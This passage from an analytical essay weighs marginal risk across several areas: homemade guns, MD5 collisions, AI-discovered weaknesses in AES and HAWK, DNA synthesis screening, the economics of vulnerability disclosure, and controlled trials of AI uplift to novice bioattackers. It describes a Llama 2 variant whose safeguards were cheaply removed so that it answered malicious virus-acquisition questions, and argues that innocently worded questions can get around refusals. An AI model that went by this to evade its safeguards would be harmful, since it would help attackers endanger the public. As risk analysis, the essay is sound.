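| Design now, build if A closes | £100,000 | 9 attacker-years | £90,000 | £190,000 |
| Wait until A closes | £90,000 | 15 attacker-years | £150,000 | £240,000 |

These figures ignore interest and assume the defender would build the guard after a closure. The middle plan comes out best because it shortens the lead time and would waste little money if the closure never happened.

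### Homemade guns

Comparing countries with different gun laws gives a rough idea of how the same route can change in importance. In much of the United States, an adult with a clean record can buy a factory-made gun from a shop, often on the same day. A design for a homemade gun adds little for that person, since making one takes more work and the gun is likely to be less reliable. The design may help someone who would fail the background check or who wants a gun without a serial number.

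Japan bans almost all private ownership of handguns. Tetsuya Yamagami built his own gun and used it to kill the former prime minister Shinzo Abe there in July 2022. In Germany, where gun buyers need a licence, a man with homemade guns attacked a synagogue in Halle in October 2019. His guns jammed repeatedly and he failed to get through the door, but he killed two people nearby.

Two attacks are too few to show how many people switch to homemade guns when they can't buy one from a shop. But Japan has far fewer gun deaths per person than the United States, so most people who might have used a shop-bought gun evidently don't build one. Strict gun laws can make homemade guns a larger share of gun violence while greatly reducing the total. Similarly, in the A, B, C example, closing A makes B matter but cuts the absolute risk by nine-tenths, so B's greater importance isn't a reason to have left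 A open.

### When the dearer route gets cheaper

T can also run out while every old route is still open. If the cost of B fell from £20,000 to £500, B would be cheaper than A, and some people who could never afford A would be able to attack.

Something similar happened to MD5, a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software often signs the fingerprint instead of the file, so if two files have the same fingerprint (a *collision*), a signature for one is also valid for the other. Somebody with a harmless file and a harmful file that collide can get the harmless one signed and attach its signature to the harmful one.

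In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues announced the first collisions in the full MD5 function. The colliding inputs were short strings of meaningless data, so criminals had no obvious use for them. Criminals also had easier options. Websites prove their identity with certificates signed by companies called certificate authorities, and some of those companies were careless. As late as December 2008 Eddy Nigg, who ran a certificate authority, obtained a certificate for mozilla.com from a competitor's reseller that had not checked who was asking.

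About a week after that, seven researchers showed that they had used some 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to create a collision, two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint. A commercial authority signed the first, which was for an ordinary website. The researchers then copied the signature to the second, which made its holder a certificate authority. They could have used it to impersonate almost any secure website, which would have been much worse than one false certificate for mozilla.com. To prevent abuse, they had given the second certificate an expiry date in the past.

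In 2012 security companies found Flame, an espionage program, on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature, so that Flame could spread disguised as a Windows update. One of Microsoft's licensing services still relied on MD5 eight years after the first collisions. Marc Stevens, a member of the 2008 team, worked out that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. They had evidently done their own research, so they might have forged the signature even if the academics had published nothing.

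A working MD5 forgery appeared four years after the first collision, but the slowest users took more than eight years to switch away from MD5. Better hash functions already existed in 2004, so the remaining work was to find every place that used MD5 and replace it.

However, we remember MD5 because it went badly, and many weaknesses in ciphers never become usable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. Even against this weakened version, the attacker would need the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is completely impractical. A large speedup is no reason to replace a cipher when the attack is still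 this far from practical.

### A signature scheme that nobody used

The other attack in Anthropic's post, on HAWK, went much further. HAWK was a method for signing digital messages, designed to resist quantum computers, and a candidate in a NIST competition. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography.

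For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. But the designers would have had to double the key size to regain the strength they had claimed, which would have removed many of the scheme's attractions.

The attack put nobody in danger, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers still withdrew it from the competition on 29 July 2026, after confirming the result that Anthropic had published the day before (The Hacker News, 2026).

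Acting early on the weakness in HAWK was right because replacing a scheme takes longer once products use it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls HAWK experimental, and replacing an experimental scheme takes little more than choosing a different candidate. If HAWK had become a standard, its users would have had to find and replace it in every product, as MD5's users did. A weakness that adds no risk today can therefore justify immediate action when acting is easy now and will be hard later.

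The speed of the discovery also bears on z in Mosca's inequality. In two years of review, experts had missed something that a model found in less than three days. Anthropic expects models to find weaknesses in other ciphers that have had little scrutiny. The company sells the model, so it has an interest in making that claim, but anyone who had counted on an unbroken scheme staying secure for 20 years should now be less sure.

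### DNA screening as a closure in progress

The Paraphrase Project's disguised toxins are of little use to a customer who can order from a company that doesn't check orders. Governments are now trying to close that easier route, and the disguise will matter more if they succeed.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) trace the American screening effort back to 2006, when a federal advisory board recommended focusing on the point where a digital sequence becomes physical DNA. Voluntary guidance followed in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* sets out the planned stages: companies would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA) from April 2025 and at least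 50 from October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the Biden framework within 90 days.

The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* When it takes full effect in October 2027, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who have to check their customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more and report any they flag. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Apart from some limited offline use, these machines must not run any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

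The policy binds only people who take federal funds, so a poisoner with private money can ignore it. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens gets no federal funding. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to.

Congress could extend the rule to the whole market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding regulations, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists a House bill from August as still in committee. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter for mandatory screening whose signers include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,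 and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to sign, since they now compete with firms that skip the checks.

Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt a law in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024 and that ministers were considering legislation in August. China has no national policy, though its largest suppliers say they screen. American rules would also affect some foreign companies, because suppliers would have to comply to sell to American buyers, who account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases.

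The easy route may be only partly closed by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes targets for that year set by Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. One is for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers. Even if that target is met, up to a fifth of companies could still be open to a dangerous order. Another target is to keep enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which companies those are. An attacker who knows where to order would therefore still have the route for years after it closed to most who don't.

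Defenders can stagger their preparations for a closure spread over several years, because some defences take much longer to build than others. The Paraphrase Project's first software patch took months, so defenders could have left it quite late. Nobody has finished software that predicts what a protein does instead of what it resembles, so its lead time is unknown, which is a reason to work on it now. NTI wants the bill to also authorise NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, which would start work on guarding the harder route while the law closes the easier one.

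A lock on new benchtop machines is worth having well before any attacker needs to use one. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the new policy applies only to newly made machines, not to the many already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, but doesn't require them to. An unrestricted machine is like a recorded message in Mosca's inequality, because it stays dangerous for years after it is sold. Suppose a machine lasts 10 years, a rule on new machines takes 1 year to come into force, and the easier ways of getting DNA close in 4 years. A machine sold just before the rule starts could keep making unscreened DNA for 7 years after the other routes have closed.

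### Three objections

The plainest objection is that the closure may never come. DNA screening gives it some support. The original American timetable lapsed, and a New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. In the A, B, C example, let p be the probability that A closes in three years. The head start is worth its cost if

p × £180,000 > (1 − p) × the cost of guarding B

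At p = 0.5 the defender should be willing to start early on a guard that costs up to £180,000. At p = 0.1 the limit is £20,000. Doubt about the closure therefore lowers the amount a defender should spend early, but that amount falls to zero only when the defender is nearly certain the route will stay open.

A second objection, often decisive, is that money for distant threats comes out of the budget for present ones. In the example, closing A is worth £900,000 a year because it stops 90 attackers. If A has a 50% chance of closing, each year of delay costs £450,000 on average, while the whole head start on B is worth £90,000. Even with no other costs, the head start would not be worth it if it delayed the closure of A by more than about ten weeks. The objection is weaker when the two jobs need different people, since the mathematicians who review signature schemes, for example, would not otherwise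 be installing patches in hospitals.

Any defence can be justified by imagining a future in which the attack it stops is the cheapest one, and researchers who want funding have an incentive to do so. I think the only protection is to ask which cheap route will close, who will close it, when, and how long the defence would take. For unscreened DNA orders, there are bills, dates and a list of the suppliers' obligations. Somebody who wanted to replace AES because of the attack on its weakened version could not say when the full cipher would become practical to break. The case for replacing MD5 was good even in 2004, because a collision had already refuted the function's main claim, replacements existed, and the change would clearly take years.

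### When every open route excuses the others

People who refuse to consider future closures can make the opposite mistake and leave a route unguarded because others are open. One official sees no point in screening DNA orders because a criminal could buy a benchtop machine. Another doesn't restrict the machines because a criminal could order from a company abroad. A maker of screening software ignores disguised sequences because some companies don't use such software. Each is right that other routes are open, as with route A and its twin.

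When routes take years to close, working on them one at a time leaves attackers with a cheap route for much longer. Suppose three equally cheap routes each take four years to close. If defenders close them one at a time, an attacker has a cheap route for 12 years, compared with four if they work on all three at once.

The existence of route B is a poor reason to leave route A unguarded, because closing A still stops most attackers. It is reasonable to leave B unguarded because A is open, but only while the time left before A may close is longer than the time needed to guard B.

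Gronvall worries that the American policy concentrates on synthetic DNA while other ways of making dangerous pathogens stay open, but still considers screening necessary. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These take years to build up, but they help against outbreaks whatever their origin, including natural ones, so a government can start on them without guessing which route will close first.

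## Does finding one more software flaw matter when so many remain?

A large program may contain hundreds of undiscovered flaws, so finding and fixing one closes only one of many routes of attack. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla found little evidence that finding and fixing these flaws was worth the effort.

People usually defend searching for flaws by saying that it is better for a researcher to find a flaw than for a criminal to find it. Rescorla agreed, but doubted that the criminal would have found it at all. *Rediscovery* is the independent finding of a flaw that someone else already knows. If it is rare, most of the flaws that researchers report would otherwise have stayed unknown. *Disclosure*, telling the vendor, the public or both, may then do more harm than good, because it gives every attacker a flaw to use on computers whose owners haven't installed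 the patch. Many owners take months to install it.

### The choice to disclose

Rescorla imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw and can either disclose it or keep quiet. Let C_pub be the harm attackers do once the flaw is public, C_priv the harm they do while only a few of them know about it and the vendor doesn't, and p the probability that attackers rediscover it.

Disclosure costs C_pub for certain. Silence costs nothing if nobody rediscovers the flaw, and C_priv + C_pub if attackers do, because the flaw will become public in the end. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected harm only if

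p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose attackers would do £1 million of harm after a flaw is published, plus £250,000 before publication if they found it first. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if p, the probability that attackers would otherwise find the flaw themselves, is above 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla used a public catalogue of flaws run by NIST. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws in a program, reports about any one version should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla looked at one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no clear decline in any of them. When Rescorla sorted 1,391 flaws by the year programmers introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. If that rate never falls, the supply is effectively endless and p is close to zero. The fastest decline Rescorla could get from the data, by ignoring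 a known bias, had a half-life of about two and a half years.

Rescorla also argued that disclosing a flaw today can be the worse choice even if attackers would eventually find it, because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. Economists express this preference as a yearly discount rate. At a rate of 3%, disclosure today is the better choice only if an attacker's future discovery of the flaw would do at least about 12% more harm. At a rate of 12%, that threshold rises to about 52%.

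People who cite this argument often leave out its limits. It covers only the routine publication of new examples of familiar kinds of flaw. Rescorla thought that research into new kinds of flaw, automatic methods of discovery and defences might well be worthwhile. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Ariel Waissbein argued that the real benefit comes when the field learns from its mistakes and finds general solutions. The calculation also changes if attackers are already using the flaw, because disclosure then brings an immediate benefit.

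### What one more flaw gives an attacker

Rescorla counted every intrusion through a published flaw as harm from publishing it. To get the marginal harm, we have to subtract the intrusions that the same attackers would have made through a different flaw. If flaws are so numerous that attackers still have plenty to use after one is fixed, then publishing one also adds little to what they can already do.

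In the example above, suppose 95% of the intrusions after publication would have happened anyway by some other route. The added harm of publication then falls from £1 million to £50,000. Suppose also that the secret attacks have no substitute, because they are aimed at careful targets who have patched everything else, so the £250,000 doesn't change. Disclosure is then worthwhile when p is above 50,000 ÷ 300,000, or about 17%, instead of 80%.

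The 95% figure is invented, but some substitution is likely. One more published flaw makes little difference to an owner who hasn't installed a patch for a year and is already exposed to many others, while an owner who installs patches within the hour is barely exposed. Publication mostly harms owners in between, who install every patch but take three weeks to do it, so a good estimate of C_pub would concentrate on them.

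The abundance of flaws therefore weakens both the case for finding another and the case for keeping it secret. It is a good reason to spend less on searching, Rescorla's main recommendation, but a weaker reason for someone who has already found a flaw not to disclose it.

### Sparse and dense flaws

In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are *sparse* or *dense*. Each repair noticeably reduces the number that remain if flaws are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense. In a speech that year, the security expert Dan Geer took up the question and proposed that the US government buy flaws at ten times any competing offer, then publish them all to disarm everybody who was hoarding them. The plan could work only if flaws were sparse, since otherwise the government could keep buying them without much reducing the number left.

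Fixing one flaw reduces risk much more when a program has few flaws than when it has many. Suppose an attacker needs one flaw and has a 5% chance of finding each of a program's flaws within a year, independently of the others. With 3 flaws, the attacker has a 14% chance of finding at least one, and fixing one flaw reduces this to just under 10%. With 100 flaws, the chance is 99.4%, and fixing one lowers it by 0.03 of a percentage point.

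Each repair helps more as fewer flaws remain. Fixing 50 of the 100 lowers the probability only to 92%, while fixing the last 10 lowers it from 40% to zero. Somebody who judged each repair on its own would never start, just as the critic in an earlier example dismissed route A because of its twin. But fixing 50 and then running out of money would leave very little protection from this attacker.

### Does the supply run down?

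Rescorla acknowledged that his data were poor. The catalogue often recorded a flaw only for recent versions of a program, so nobody could tell how old the flaw was. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter sought better data from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and published their results in 2006 as *Milk or Wine*.

The researchers combined OpenBSD's security page with four public databases, then searched the program's complete record of changes by hand to find when each flaw entered the code and when it was repaired. They found 140 flaws in 15 versions over seven and a half years, and 87 of those flaws were already in the first version they studied, from May 1998.

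Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42. By a statistical model's estimate, people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave roughly 40. But finding half of the old flaws had taken at least 2.6 years, so an attacker who discovered one in 1998 could have expected to use it for a long time.

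This is good evidence that the supply of flaws was running down in one program, but weaker evidence about software in general. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because if they found no decline there, they would be unlikely to find one anywhere else. The decline they did find may not occur in programs whose developers care less about security. They also couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may have come from people losing interest. Only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably.

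Shi, Zou and colleagues found a similar trend in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. New features can bring in new flaws while researchers are still removing the old ones. This had a limited effect in OpenBSD, because at least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first.

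### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The other disputed number is p. Rescorla had assumed that people find flaws in random order, in which case two people searching a large program will seldom find the same one. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on the mailing list that long experience suggested the flaws he found were ones other people were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

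Three studies have since put figures on it.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, counted rediscoveries using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which name the people who reported each flaw. He counted a rediscovery only when a finder's public report or a letter to him confirmed that the work was independent. By that test, 14 of the 182 credited flaws had two or three separate finders.

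*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, used rare data from a private group of researchers, covering more than 200 flaws and the exploits the group had built for them over 14 years. The study counted how many of the flaws had since become public through someone else. About 5.8% of the stock did in a typical year, less than 1% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

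In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 serious flaws from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it. Their first version relied on labels in Chrome's database, some of which marked duplicate reports by the same person or by Google's automatic testing system. After criticism, they checked the records by hand, and the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points.

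| Study | What counts as a rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft credits independent finders of one flaw | 7.7% before the patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | A privately held flaw becomes public through others | 5.8% a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Two parties report the same flaw | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% (OpenSSL) to 21.9% (Android) |

The last two rates differ partly because they describe different flaws. The private group kept flaws that were useful for breaking into computers, and it may have looked in places that other people neglected. A larger crowd found the flaws in the public records, and many of these people used similar tools and sought the same rewards. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that its users rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level down. If difficult, valuable flaws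 are less likely to be found a second time, the private group's rate should be low.

The two studies also counted different events over different periods. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the patch, since nobody gains much by reporting a flaw that is already public. A vendor that takes longer to write patches will therefore seem to have more rediscovery. Incomplete records also hide some rediscoveries. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one, so the data do not count it as a rediscovery.

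None of these rates is quite p, because an attacker who rediscovers a flaw tells nobody and won't appear in any vendor's records. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly notes that the RAND figures measure how often secret flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy want to know how often a rival spy agency finds them. Ablon and Bogart also warn that a low rate doesn't by itself establish how dense flaws are. Flaws may be so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, or they may be few and very hard to find.

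The studies do refute the idea that p is close to zero, but that alone doesn't overturn Rescorla's conclusion. His inequality can be rearranged to show how much worse the secret attacks must be than the public ones:

C_priv ÷ C_pub > (1 − p) ÷ p

If the chance of rediscovery is 5.8%, the secret attacks would have to do about 16 times as much harm. The figure falls to about 7 times at 12.7% and one and a half times at 40%. So the case for disclosure depends at least as much on keeping C_pub small as on the rediscovery rate. If attackers would have used other flaws anyway, or if most owners install the patch automatically within a day, a modest chance of rediscovery is enough to justify disclosure. Rescorla himself said that automatic patching would make disclosure look better, and it has become far more common since 2004.

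### Where a repair can spread

In their 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. They were writing for AI researchers whose ideas about openness came from computer security. The balance depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everybody to adopt it.

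Software does well on the last two points. Once a programmer has corrected a faulty line, the vendor can send the correction to a hundred million computers at almost no cost. If somebody published a way to make a virus more contagious, however, a vaccine might take a year to develop, and health services would then have to make and deliver billions of doses. Some weaknesses have no repair. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore cautioned against assuming that the openness that works for software will work for AI research, where a misuse may have no patch.

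The same test also distinguishes between kinds of software. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the vendor no longer maintains the program, so no patch will ever come. Publishing such a flaw in an old hospital scanner is more like publishing the virus than publishing a flaw in a web browser. The hospital can still disconnect the scanner, but only if it knows it has one, and it may need to keep using it. For such software, a researcher has reason to withhold the working details, as the Paraphrase Project did in biology, while still warning the owners.

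### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later broke HAWK, but withheld it from general release because of what the company called a leap in hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding them.

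In Rescorla's inequality, better exploitation mostly raises C_pub, which makes publishing a flaw more dangerous, while better finding raises p, which makes keeping quiet about it more dangerous. The private group that Ablon and Bogart studied needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, which gave careful owners about three weeks to install a patch. If a model can do this in a day, an attacker who reads about a flaw on Monday can use it on Tuesday. On Epoch AI's evidence, the clearer effect of Mythos Preview was to make unpatched computers less safe after an announcement, which is a reason to speed up patching whatever researchers decide about disclosure.

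Some critics of the announcement claimed that smaller, cheaper models could find the same flaws. This is the neighbour's argument again, and whether it is right depends on what the smaller models had to do. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model spots the flaw 90% of the time when it sees the right function, but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the sound functions. If it searches the whole program, it will produce about 500 false alarms and, probably, one real find, and an attacker will have to check them all. The 90% rate alone may make this model sound nearly as good as the best one, so a fair comparison would give both models the whole program and the same budget, and would count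 the work of checking the results.

If the critics are right that small models find the same flaws, though, holding back Mythos Preview would do less to slow attackers down. Its marginal risk would be lower, and the case for restricting it would be weaker. But attackers with cheap models could also find the flaws on Glasswing's list, so repairing them would be more urgent.

### When everyone searches with the same tool

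Rescorla's low p depended on people looking in different places. Ozment listed reasons they might not, starting with their use of similar tools. That reason has become much stronger. OpenAI's Codex Security, an AI tool for finding flaws, independently identified the faulty code behind four of six flaws later fixed in one release of dnsmasq, a program in many home routers. Six flaws are too few to estimate a rate, but two-thirds is far above anything in the older studies.

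Suppose a program has 2,000 flaws and two teams each find 100 of them. If both teams find flaws at random, they should have about 5 in common. If both run the same model over the same code, they might have 80 in common. A high rediscovery rate is therefore weak evidence that flaws are sparse when the teams use the same model.

It would also make the sparse-or-dense question less important, because the risk to a defender depends on how many flaws attackers can find with the tools they have. Once the defender had repaired those 100 flaws, an attacker with the same model would find little, and would have to wait for a better model or search by hand. The repairs would therefore help, although by Geer's standard they would be nearly worthless because 1,900 flaws would remain. The defender would have to search again with each new generation of models, preferably before attackers got access to it.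 Project Glasswing is an attempt to get that head start. If Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is a fair guide to how far ahead the model was, the head start is useful but short.

A shared tool also undermines Rescorla's point about delay. Putting off a harm for several years may be worth something, but at a discount rate of 12% a year, a one-month delay reduces the harm's present value by only about 1%. If attackers are almost certain to find the same flaw within weeks, disclosure is better unless the secret attacks would do practically no harm.

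That conclusion depends on attackers using their models to search the same program. Thousands of people examine popular browsers, but hardly anyone may ever look at the software in a particular brand of water pump. For the pump, p could still be low and C_pub could be high because owners rarely install patches, so Rescorla's advice could still be sound.

### More reports than repairs

Keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready, as the Paraphrase Project did, is called *coordinated disclosure*. The researcher usually sets a deadline, because some vendors would otherwise delay the patch. The American coordinating centre CERT/CC normally allowed 45 days under the policy that Ozment described in 2005, but in one of his Microsoft cases the patch took 758 days.

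The arrangement works only while the flaw stays secret. Herr and colleagues found that, even before AI, 13.9% of Android flaws had a second report within about a month and 20.2% within three months. Keeping a flaw secret for the extra two months therefore carried about a 6% chance that somebody else would report it. For Chrome, the increase was less than 3 percentage points. If AI models make rediscovery faster, the same deadline puts users at greater risk and should be shortened.

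However, the people who write the patches may be unable to work any faster. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after each program. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. The true share is probably higher, because some of the rest may be recent, trivial, or repaired without anybody updating the ledger. But the gap is large enough to suggest that finding flaws is no longer what limits defenders.

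This leads back to a version of Rescorla's conclusion, but for a different reason. Suppose a maintainer can repair 20 flaws a month and has 200 waiting. A new report that goes to the back of the queue will wait ten months, and in the meantime one more group of people knows about the flaw. The report does some good only if the flaw is serious enough for the maintainer to repair it ahead of others, which delays those repairs.

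Choosing the right flaws to repair therefore matters more than finding additional ones. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws. If the flaws in Anthropic's ledger were typical, that would be about 71 of the 5,083. A maintainer who repaired 217 at random would catch about 3 of those 71, while one who knew which flaws attackers would exploit could repair them all. Nobody can know that, but Herr and colleagues suggest that when two flaws are equally severe, maintainers should start with the one other people are more likely to find. A team could estimate that likelihood by running cheap, widely available models over the same code, then first repair the flaws those models also find.

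The finder can also shorten the queue by sending a tested patch with the report, or by rewriting a section of code to remove a whole family of flaws. Fixing a flaw without announcing it is less promising. Rescorla thought vendors who don't publish their code might be able to do this, but mentioned rumours that attackers compared old and new versions to see what had changed. Google's threat researchers now suspect attackers of using AI to make these comparisons.

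A flaw is easiest to deal with before the software is released, when the only burden is the work of finding and fixing it. No customer has to install a patch, and attackers learn nothing from the repair. C_pub is therefore zero, and Rescorla's inequality favours fixing the flaw however many others remain, as long as there is any chance that an attacker would find it later.

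## How much does AI add to what a would-be bioattacker could already do?

People who warn that a chatbot could help somebody build a biological weapon usually hear that the same information is on the internet. This is the neighbour's argument again, but here researchers can test part of it by measuring uplift on a set task:

uplift = success rate with the model and the internet − success rate with the internet alone

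The people with only the internet are the *control group*. Their success rate is the baseline in the formula for marginal risk, and without it the researchers couldn't tell how much the model added. Suppose 30% of the people with the model complete the task. The model has added 2 percentage points if 28% of the control group also complete it, and 25 points if only 5% do.

Search engines now show AI-written answers, which researchers have to block for the internet-only control group. That group therefore represents a pre-AI baseline and has fewer tools than a real attacker has today.

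### An experiment without a control group

The need for a control group became a public dispute in 2023. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The participants, who ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours. They asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 openly malicious questions. The ordinary version almost always refused, while the other, whose safeguards had been removed for about $200, nearly always tried to help.

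Nobody gathered all the necessary information, though one person came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire such viruses, no matter how good the models' safeguards were at release.

The blogger 1a3orn objected that no group had worked with a search engine alone. The researchers had drawn up their checklist of the necessary information from online sources and scientific papers, so an expert could evidently find it without a model, but nobody had tested how much of it a beginner could find without one. The experiment compared two versions of Llama 2, and the gap between them measures how much the safeguards withhold, not how much the model adds to what people can find on the internet.

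1a3orn also asked whether a lack of information is what stops people. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, and a better physics tutor wouldn't help much with that.

A co-author of the paper replied online, conceding that a control group would have made the study much more rigorous and that the results did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The team had discussed having a control group but decided against it. The co-author was still concerned about future models, because a model can act as a cheap tutor and answer the specific question a beginner is stuck on. The co-author asked anyone confident that models wouldn't help a bioterrorist whether they would also bet on models having almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years.

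That argument is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks models will never help. But it concerns the direction of the effect, so a critic could accept it and still think the effect was small. The argument would also be just as strong without the experiment.

1a3orn argued that an AI tutor that teaches bioweapons adds little to one that teaches biotechnology, because most laboratory questions sound innocent. If this is right, an attacker gains little from a model without safeguards, since a model with safeguards will answer the same questions when they are worded innocently. Refusing malicious questions would also provide little protection.

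### The trials of 2024

Two studies soon added the missing comparison group. In one, RAND had 36 people, some experts and some novices, plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly. A difference is *statistically significant* if chance alone would seldom produce one as large, usually less than 5% of the time. Plans made with one of the two models RAND tested were slightly worse than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other were slightly better. The participants used the public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them.

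OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving some in each group a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but OpenAI did not find the effect statistically significant. In a later pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten novices did real laboratory work, and the result was also not statistically significant.

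These trials gave measured support to the critic's view, but only for the models of the time, which were far weaker than today's. Planning an attack on paper is also only part of carrying one out.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

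Everybody then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals, but had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

There were five tasks, and three of them formed a core sequence that stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. The participants worked with a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The team had decided in advance that the main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks. The table combines that result with the rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

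| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the control group and four in the model group finished the core sequence. The P-value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the models would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

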